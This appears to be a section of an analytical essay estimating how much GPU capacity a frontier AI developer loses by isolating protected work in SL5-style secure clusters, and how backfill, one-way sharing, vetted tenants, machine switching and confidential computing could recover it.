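### Splitting one fleet in two

Suppose a developer's secure work and its ordinary work each need 40,000 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation of 6,000. The developer wants enough machines to meet demand 95 percent of the time, which means a multiplier of 1.645 in the headroom formula. Each separate fleet then needs

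40,000 + 1.645 × 6,000 = 49,870 GPUs

or 99,740 for the two. If one fleet can do both kinds of work, the total depends on how the two demands move together.

| Correlation between secure and ordinary demand | GPUs in one fleet | Extra GPUs after the split |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 89,870 | 11% |
| 0 (independent) | 93,960 | 6% |
| +0.5 | 97,100 | 3% |

The percentages would be the same for a fleet ten times as large if demand still varied by 15 percent. The 15 percent is an assumption. If demand varied by 7.5 percent, the loss from splitting two independent demands would be about 3 percent, and if it varied by 30 percent, the loss would be about 11 percent.

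Demand in the enclave and the outer zone could have a correlation of −0.5 if a developer serves customers by day and runs research at night. Positive correlation is plausible when AI agents do the research. An agent's protected model runs inside the enclave, while the experiments the agent starts run in the outer zone, so demand in both tends to rise together. The split then requires few extra machines, but if either side is full, the agent's work stops, even with thousands of free GPUs on the other side.

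These figures are lower than the 20 to 30 percent Google found when it simulated separating production and batch jobs, because the example assumes that neither kind of work can wait.

Suppose customers need 40,000 GPUs on average and 60,000 at their daily peak, while research also needs 40,000 on average but can run at any hour. A single fleet of 80,000 can handle both, because research uses whatever the customers don't need. Separate fleets would need 60,000 GPUs for customers and 40,000 for research, a total of 100,000, or 25 percent more. A developer would lose this much only if nearly all of its research had to move into the secure cluster. If it kept enough experiments outside to use the GPUs that customers leave idle, it would avoid most of the loss.

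Dividing the secure side into separate enclaves increases the loss further. The next table shows the case where secure demand consists of equal, independent parts, each tied to its own enclave.

| Arrangement | GPUs needed | Extra, compared with one fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One fleet for everything | 93,960 | – |
| Ordinary fleet and one enclave | 99,740 | 6% |
| Ordinary fleet and two enclaves | 103,830 | 11% |
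| Ordinary fleet and four enclaves | 109,610 | 17% |

With four enclaves, the developer loses almost three times as much utilization as with one. The extra enclaves would add no loss if demand in all of them rose and fell exactly together. They would also add less if they mostly handled requests, which are easier to balance between enclaves than training.

Dividing secure GPUs among more enclaves also reduces the size of the largest job a developer can run. Each of the four enclaves in the table has about 15,000 GPUs, so none could hold a training run that needs 20,000, even if 30,000 secure GPUs were free across all four. A developer would probably put most of its secure machines in one place for this reason alone.

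### Busy machines doing less valuable work

All these losses may well be small in practice. The examples count every GPU above average demand as idle, but a developer short of computing power always has something else to run. Anthropic was willing to pay extra for $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in one quarter, which suggests that its shortage was severe. Meta kept 98 percent of its training machines allocated by letting teams queue extra low-priority jobs. Since experiments make up most R&D computing and can usually wait, an isolated developer could plausibly do the same.

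The counterargument is that the extra jobs are worth less, because the developer would already have been running them if they were the most valuable work available. The testing rule further limits which jobs the developer can choose to run inside an enclave.

A simple model of research gives some idea of how much less. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula proposed by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

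software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D computing)^0.45

Labor can be human or AI. Tadepalli reasons that researchers need computing to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running. In this model, doubling the computing while keeping the same researchers speeds up progress by only 37 percent. One more GPU adds 45 percent as much as the average GPU does.

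That number can be combined with the split of two independent fleets, which needed about 5,780 extra GPUs. Let b be the share of idle GPU-hours that low-priority work fills, and let w be the value of one of those hours compared with an hour of planned work. Then

net loss = extra GPUs × (1 − b·w)

The table sets b at 90 percent.

| Value of low-priority work compared with planned work | Allocation rate, one fleet | Allocation rate, two fleets | Net loss from the split |
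|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 98.5% | 98.0% | 0.6% |
| 45% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 5.6% |

Both arguments can be right about the same cluster. The allocation rates differ by only half a percentage point, and they are the same in every row, so isolation adds almost no idle time. But those rates don't show that the developer has bought 6 percent more machines to do the same planned work. Whether the extra machines are worth the money depends on what they do.

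The 45 percent figure comes from a model, not a measurement, and it applies to research as a whole rather than to the next job in the queue. It could also change as AI agents take over more research. Idle hours would become rarer, because agents can propose and write experiments at any hour. Each idle hour would also lose more value, because doubling research labor raises the value of an extra GPU by 46 percent in the same formula.

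### A secure site of the wrong size

The developer has to choose the size of a secure site long before it knows how much protected work it will have. The analysis so far has assumed that the developer knows its average demand exactly.

With the two separate fleets, suppose the developer predicted total demand correctly but misjudged the split. Secure work averages 32,000 GPUs instead of 40,000, and ordinary work averages 48,000. About 17,900 secure GPUs are then idle on average, while the ordinary fleet runs short 38 percent of the time. If the error goes the other way, secure work waits while ordinary GPUs sit idle. In a single fleet, misjudging the split has no effect if the standard deviations stay the same.

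Rapid growth makes large forecasting errors likely. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing has been increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a developer plans a site two years ahead and expects its needs to grow fourfold each year, it will build for 16 times its present demand. If its needs instead grow threefold each year, it will need only nine times as much, and 44 percent of the site will have no planned work when it opens.

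At threefold growth, demand would fill the overbuilt site after about six months. If a developer instead planned for threefold growth and got fourfold, the site could handle only 56 percent of the protected work, and the shortage would get worse until another site opened. Overbuilding is therefore safer than underbuilding while growth lasts, but more expensive if growth stops.

A developer's outlook can change quickly. *An update on AI's most important number*, by Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), reports that Anthropic's revenue run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors reports results that imply quarterly revenue then grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Revenue is an imperfect measure of demand for machines, especially at a secure site, where much of the computing would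 be for internal research. Still, a planner who projected any one of those quarterly growth rates over two years would have been far off.

Anthropic signs contracts for machines years ahead, when it can only estimate how much money they will earn. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that too little capacity could send customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company unable to pay for it. He says Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Kahn (2026) emphasizes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that some of the company's contracts require payment even for unused capacity, while its own customers can leave at any time.

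A company that commits to so little capacity will often need more, and Anthropic has probably made up the difference with short-term capacity. Its spending on computing rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third, and it attributes most of the fall in its adjusted operating margin, from 19 to 15 percent, to the short-term machines. Short-term capacity would not have been available for protected work, so Anthropic would have had to commit to more capacity from the start or leave some work undone.

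A developer can secure data center space early and order some of its chips later, when it knows more about what it needs. Anthropic does this, according to Cape Fear Advisors. An empty hall costs much less than one full of idle GPUs. The same approach could work for a secure site, though the developer would have to allow time to inspect and test the chips. The building would still be a large financial risk. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars.

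Policy could also change how much secure capacity a developer needs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers allocate their computing. Anthropic says it would expect its own numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow the frontier. A site built for training could then be underused.

The biggest jump may come from the security rules themselves. Once a developer decides that a new model needs SL5 protection, all further training, study and use of that model has to move into the secure cluster. The task force's six-month target for the switch is shorter than the time it takes to build a large data center, so the developer would have to own a suitable site already and run ordinary work there until it needed the space. If the site were half the size the new model required, the developer could have idle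 GPUs elsewhere that it couldn't use for its most important work.

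## Can an isolated cluster win back the lost capacity?

A developer with idle GPUs on one side of a security boundary and jobs queued on the other can recover part of the lost capacity without giving up isolation. It can fill the idle time with its own low-priority jobs, bring in less sensitive work, share the site with other vetted organizations, or move machines across the boundary after clearing them. It could also use chips that encrypt their work, so that tenants who distrust each other can share hardware. The first two options fit the SL5 draft best and could recover most of a large developer's loss, unless most of its idle GPUs are in weight enclaves.

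### Backfill inside the boundary

Backfill depends on priorities and on preemption, or stopping a running job to make room for a more urgent one. It doesn't require any work or data to cross the security boundary.

Preemption wastes some computing time, as hardware failures do. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, considered that loss when they specified a supercomputer called Red Storm. Tomkins and Camp (2003), in *Architectural Requirements for the Red Storm Computing System*, point out that saving checkpoints more often leaves less work to repeat but makes the calculation take longer and puts more load on the disks. A standard approximation is

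share of time lost = d/t + t/(2m) + r/m

where d is the time to save a checkpoint, t the time between checkpoints, m the average time between interruptions, and r the time to restart. The loss is smallest when t = √(2dm).

Suppose a job needs two minutes to save a checkpoint and five to restart, and the scheduler stops it without warning every eight hours on average. The best interval between checkpoints is then about 44 minutes, and the job loses about 10 percent of its time. If the scheduler gives two minutes' warning, the job can save just before it stops, and it loses 1.5 percent. A developer that runs its own scheduler can guarantee that warning.

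Finding enough suitable work is harder. In the split-fleet example, about 10,000 of the secure side's 49,870 GPUs were idle on average. That is 240,000 GPU-hours a day, enough for 375 experiments using 64 GPUs for ten hours each. A large developer could probably think of that many, especially with help from AI agents, but only some of them would be allowed in an enclave.

Testing and signing every program is one obstacle. The SL5 draft creates another by placing systems outside the enclaves if they do not need direct access to the weights. Read strictly, this rule would prevent an enclave from running an unrelated experiment on a small model, even if the code had passed every test.

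That leaves work on the protected model. The developer can test the model, study how it works internally, have it attempt tasks for reinforcement learning, or use it to write training data. Much of this work runs the same program on new inputs, so one approval could presumably cover thousands of jobs.

The cap on outgoing data limits some of these jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 idle GPUs each write 1,000 tokens of training data per second, at four bytes per token. They would produce 50 gigabytes, the monthly limit in RAND's SL5 benchmark, in about 21 minutes. The developer would have to use any data beyond that inside the enclave.

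Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data out of the enclave. It could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combine many results into a few numbers, or release only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models in the outer zone would then carry out. Jobs that end in a test score or a short plan are therefore well suited to filling an enclave's idle capacity.

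The outer zone has far more work to choose from because it accepts experiments whose code no human has fully reviewed. When backfill ran in 90 percent of the idle hours, and each backfilled hour was worth 45 percent of an hour of planned work, the net loss from splitting the fleet was 3.7 percent. If an enclave's rules allowed backfill in only half of the idle hours, the net loss would be 4.8 percent.

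### Bringing less sensitive work in

The rules on outgoing data are meant to keep secrets inside the cluster, so work that contains no secrets can move in more easily than secret work can move out. Even this one-way sharing can recover a lot of the lost capacity.

Suppose that in the split-fleet example, ordinary work may use idle secure GPUs, but secure work may never use ordinary ones. The developer can then keep its 49,870 secure GPUs and cut the ordinary fleet from 49,870 to about 44,090. Both kinds of work still have enough GPUs at least 95 percent of the time, and the total is 93,960, the same as a fully shared fleet would need.

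Only about 2 percent of ordinary work has to move. Ordinary demand exceeds 44,090 GPUs about a quarter of the time, and the overflow averages about 880 GPUs. The developer can choose the jobs that are easiest to clear.

Live customer traffic is a poor choice, because the SL5 Network must not contain anything the public can reach. The developer could instead move some of its own experiments from the ordinary fleet to the secure site and use the freed GPUs to serve customers.

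Under the SL5 draft, all data from outside first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for content that could harm or manipulate a model, such as poisoned training data. If the software flags something or gives an unclear result, people review it. The rule covers anything an AI model might take as input, including code and configuration files.

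Screening takes time, and a surge in customer demand may last only a few hours. The developer would therefore need to screen experiments in advance and keep them inside, ready to run. Experiments that use data already in the SL5 Network would be the easiest to prepare.

Each new piece of outside data also gives an attacker another possible way in. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. A developer that already brings in large amounts of web data for training may add little risk with a few more experiments. The added risk could be much larger for a site that only runs finished models.

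One-way sharing helps only if the idle GPUs are on the secure side. In the earlier forecasting example, the developer overestimated its secure work, and about 17,900 secure GPUs were idle while the ordinary fleet was often short. The shortage averaged about 1,570 GPUs, so the secure site could cover nearly all of it, but the remaining idle GPUs would still need other work. If the developer had underestimated its secure work, idle ordinary GPUs could not have run the excess secure work. This is a reason to build the secure side slightly too large rather than too small.

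The secure GPUs would also need to be in the outer zone, because the draft's sentence about direct access to weights would probably keep most ordinary work out of an enclave.

### Sharing among vetted tenants

Several organizations that meet the same security standard could share one secure site. Cloud providers that handle secret information for the US Defense Department already work under such a standard, Impact Level 6, according to the *SL5 Control Catalog*.

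The nuclear weapons laboratories have shared classified machines for decades. Red Storm served Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore (Ballance, 2008, *The Sandia HPC Story*). Distance wasn't much of an obstacle. *Red Storm Infrastructure* (Ballance, Noe and colleagues, 2005) reports transfers of 200 megabytes per second between the sites over an encrypted 1,100-mile link. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) described a centralized classified computing environment for the country's nuclear security organizations, with Livermore as its main data center.

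The pooling formula gives the size that such a pool needs. With n equal tenants whose demands have a correlation of ρ, each tenant's headroom shrinks to this share of what it would need alone:

remaining headroom = √([1 + (n − 1)·ρ] / n)

| Tenants | Independent demands | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 74% | 87% |
| 4 | 50% | 57% | 79% |
| 10 | 32% | 44% | 74% |
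| 100 | 10% | 33% | 71% |

At a correlation of 0.1, halving the headroom takes six tenants instead of four, and at 0.5 no number of tenants is enough.

A developer whose secure demand averages 40,000 GPUs, with a standard deviation of 6,000, would need 10 percent fewer secure machines if it pooled with three similar tenants and their demands were independent. If their demands had a correlation of 0.5, it would need 4 percent fewer. There are only a few frontier developers, and they tend to be busy at the same time, so a pool of AI companies alone would probably save closer to 4 percent. A government agency with unrelated work would be a more useful partner than another AI company.

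Such a partner might also need the machine urgently. In early 2008, the agency that oversees US nuclear weapons provided the Red Storm supercomputer to the Missile Defense Agency, which was planning to shoot down a failing satellite. Sandia simulated thousands of variations of the strike before the interception on February 20, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm Case Study* (2019). The government later had Sandia turn one of its weapons computing facilities into a center for broader national security work, according to the laboratory's *National Security Computing Center open for business*. An AI developer that shares computers this way would need to know whose jobs stop in an emergency.

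From SL3 upward, RAND's benchmarks allow no other tenant on a device that holds weights, so even vetted tenants couldn't run on the same machine at the same time. The site would have to assign whole servers or racks to one tenant at a time and clear the data from them between tenants. Spare machines and parts would be simpler to share, because they have never held anyone's weights. Tenants could also share security-cleared repair technicians.

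Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft has no rules for shared sites. It lets each organization decide which of its models need protection and have its own security chief or site security manager accredit the facility. Competitors sharing a building would have to accept one another's judgment or agree on an outside authority.

### Switching machines between security levels

Periods processing means using one machine for information at different classification levels at different times, and clearing the machine in between. The US government has long had rules on this. *ISL 2007-01* (2007), a letter to defense contractors, lists one requirement for clearing memory and storage and another for reviewing the software used in periods processing, and marks both as rescinded.

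Red Storm was designed so that a large part of the machine could switch between classified and unclassified work. Sandia wrote nearly all its programs on the unclassified side but had to run much of the resulting work on the classified side, and university partners also needed large-scale unclassified access. Tomkins and Camp concluded that switching was the only practical solution.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm* (2006) describes a machine with 10,368 compute processors, of which 2,688 were normally classified, another 2,688 were normally unclassified, and the 4,992 in the middle could join either side. Special cabinets physically disconnected the middle section from whichever side was not using it. Either side could have between 26 and 74 percent of the processors.

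The switch was secure mainly because the middle section could not store anything permanently. The processing cabinets had no hard drives, according to Sandia Technology's *Red Storm rising*, so staff did not have to move or erase any disks. Ballance adds that the classified side could not write lasting data to any switchable part. A changeover took roughly an hour. Red Storm's predecessor, ASCI Red, could switch without restarting, but as of 2008 Red Storm could not.

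Sandia had to duplicate almost all the equipment supporting the processors. Each side had its own 256 nodes for logins and data transfer and more than 200 terabytes of disk storage. Ballance and colleagues also describe separate networks, tape archives, and clusters for analyzing results. An AI developer would likewise need two sets of storage and support machines, which would offset part of the saving in GPUs.

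A machine that isn't built for switching takes much longer to move. Livermore accepted its El Capitan supercomputer in October 2024 and at first used it for unclassified work, including a prize-winning tsunami warning system (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). England, Tomaschke and Futral (2025) told users in *El Capitan Systems* that the move to the classified side would start on March 17, 2025, and that no data on the main file system would be preserved. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *ASC Newsletter Volume 8 Issue 3* dates the transition to the end of March, so the move probably took about two weeks.

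Staff then had to check that the system still worked and adapt programs to it, and they planned to begin regular production in September. Much of that delay was probably due to the machine being new. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that early users were running on the classified system by summer.

Switching recovers capacity only if the machines would otherwise be idle for longer than both changeovers take:

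time recovered = idle spell − time to clear the machines − time to restore them

If a secure cluster is idle for eight hours a night and each changeover takes an hour, six hours are left for ordinary work. The next table also shows the result for two-week changeovers, assuming a machine like El Capitan could return as quickly as it moved.

| Idle spell | Recovered if each changeover takes one hour | Recovered if each takes two weeks |
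|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 75% | Nothing |
| 7 days | 99% | Nothing |
| 60 days | Over 99% | 53% |
| 9 months | Over 99% | 90% |

A developer with slow changeovers could therefore still use the long gap between two large training runs. But it would need to know in advance how long the gap will last, because urgent secure work would have to wait two weeks for the machines to return.

Only a small part of the fleet needs to be switchable. In the split-fleet example, the developer could permanently assign 44,090 GPUs to each side and switch the other 5,780, or 6 percent of the total, between them. Unlike one-way sharing, switching also helps when the secure side is short of machines. It would recover nearly all of the loss if the developer could switch GPUs as quickly as demand shifts.

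Modern GPU servers are harder to clear than Red Storm's processors were, because they often contain local drives and many of their chips have firmware (built-in software) that an attacker could rewrite. Staff would have to make sure that no weights leave with the machine and that no hidden program comes back with it. A switchable server should probably have no drives and load its software from the network each time it starts.

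Thiergart and colleagues do not discuss switching. Their requirement that AI chips in an enclave accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and check it at every start, would make switching safer. But under their other rules, a returning machine might need another physical inspection, which could add days to each changeover.

Switching racks between an enclave and the outer zone looks more realistic than switching them between the SL5 Network and the internet. Machines in both zones stay inside the same kind of hardened facility, so an attacker has fewer chances to tamper with them. The switchable racks would still need the heavy radio shielding that enclaves require.

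Government practice also suggests that some hardware can never leave a secure cluster. ASCI Red switched between classified and unclassified work, but Sandia had it "reduced to rubble for security reasons" when it retired the machine, according to Ballance.

### Confidential computing

Normal encryption protects data in storage and on networks, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing also protects the data during processing. If it were reliable enough, a developer could run a secret model on hardware shared with other tenants and managed by someone else.

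Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft published by NIST, explain how to run an encrypted AI model on a rented machine:

1. The machine sets up a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the operating system and other tenants cannot read.
2. The hardware produces a signed report on its configuration and the software in that area. This is called attestation.
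3. A separate service compares the report with the owner's policy.
4. If everything matches, the service releases the key, and the machine decrypts the model inside the protected area.

GPUs complicate this because they are separate from the host processor, the server's main chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes several designs. In the strictest, only the GPU has the key, so the host passes along encrypted data it cannot read. In another, the host decrypts the data in its own protected environment, re-encrypts it, and sends it to the GPU. If the GPU has no protection of its own, the system can attach it to the host's protected environment.

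This encryption can slow a job down. The slowdown may be minor when a GPU answers requests, because it can load the weights once and then exchange fairly small amounts of text with the host. Training is more vulnerable to slowdown because GPUs constantly exchange large amounts of data with one another, and the SL5 draft requires encryption on those links too. Allocated GPUs would then work less efficiently, so a shared cluster could have a higher allocation rate and still do less useful work.

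Sharing with confidential computing is worthwhile only if it saves more machines than the slowdown costs:

largest acceptable slowdown = 1 − (machines needed when sharing ÷ machines needed separately)

For the ten small tenants in the pooling example, the limit is 28 percent. For the split fleet it is about 6 percent, or about 11 percent if only the secure half of the work must run in protected mode. A large developer therefore has much less room for overhead than a small one.

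RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 where it is available, but as an additional layer of protection. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it requires hardware that resists physical attacks, a key that never leaves the protected environment, and code that experts have audited and signed in advance.

Current chips do not meet these conditions. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checking depend on the host processor's protected environment. An attacker who breaks into that environment could also get past the GPU's defenses. Commercial products are also not designed to stop physical attacks, though a state's intelligence service might well bribe a technician or tamper with a server.

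Attackers might also combine individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. One possible defense is a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the AI chip controls its own memory and its firmware checks the order of tasks. Another is to allow only larger blocks of code that experts have checked as a whole. Chip makers need years to add new security features, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

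Even with better chips, an SL5 developer could not use the public cloud, because the draft would still forbid outside connections. Confidential computing could be more useful inside the perimeter, where it might let two research teams with different secrets share one enclave instead of each having its own. At SL4, a specialized cloud service might use it to protect weights, although RAND would still want the hardware in a separate room.

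### Capacity recovered and trust required

The table compares the remedies for a large developer, using the split-fleet example where it applies.

| Remedy | What it can recover | Status in the SL5 draft | What security staff must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfill | Most idle hours in the outer zone, fewer in an enclave; each is worth less than planned work | Allowed, but enclaves accept only tested and signed programs | The tests that programs pass before they run |
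| Less sensitive work brought in | Up to the full 6% loss from the split, if the secure side has idle GPUs | Allowed in the outer zone after screening; doubtful in enclaves | Screening that sophisticated attackers may be able to defeat |
| Vetted tenants | Half of the headroom with four independent tenants; a fifth at a correlation of 0.5 | Not covered | Other tenants' staff, the site's operator, and the clearing of machines between tenants |
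| Switching machines | Nearly all of the 6%, if changeovers are fast enough | Not covered | That no secrets leave with a machine and no hidden programs return with it |
| Confidential computing | The saving from sharing, minus the slowdown | Required in enclaves as an extra layer, not as a replacement for isolation | The chip maker's design, firmware and keys, and on Blackwell also the host processor |
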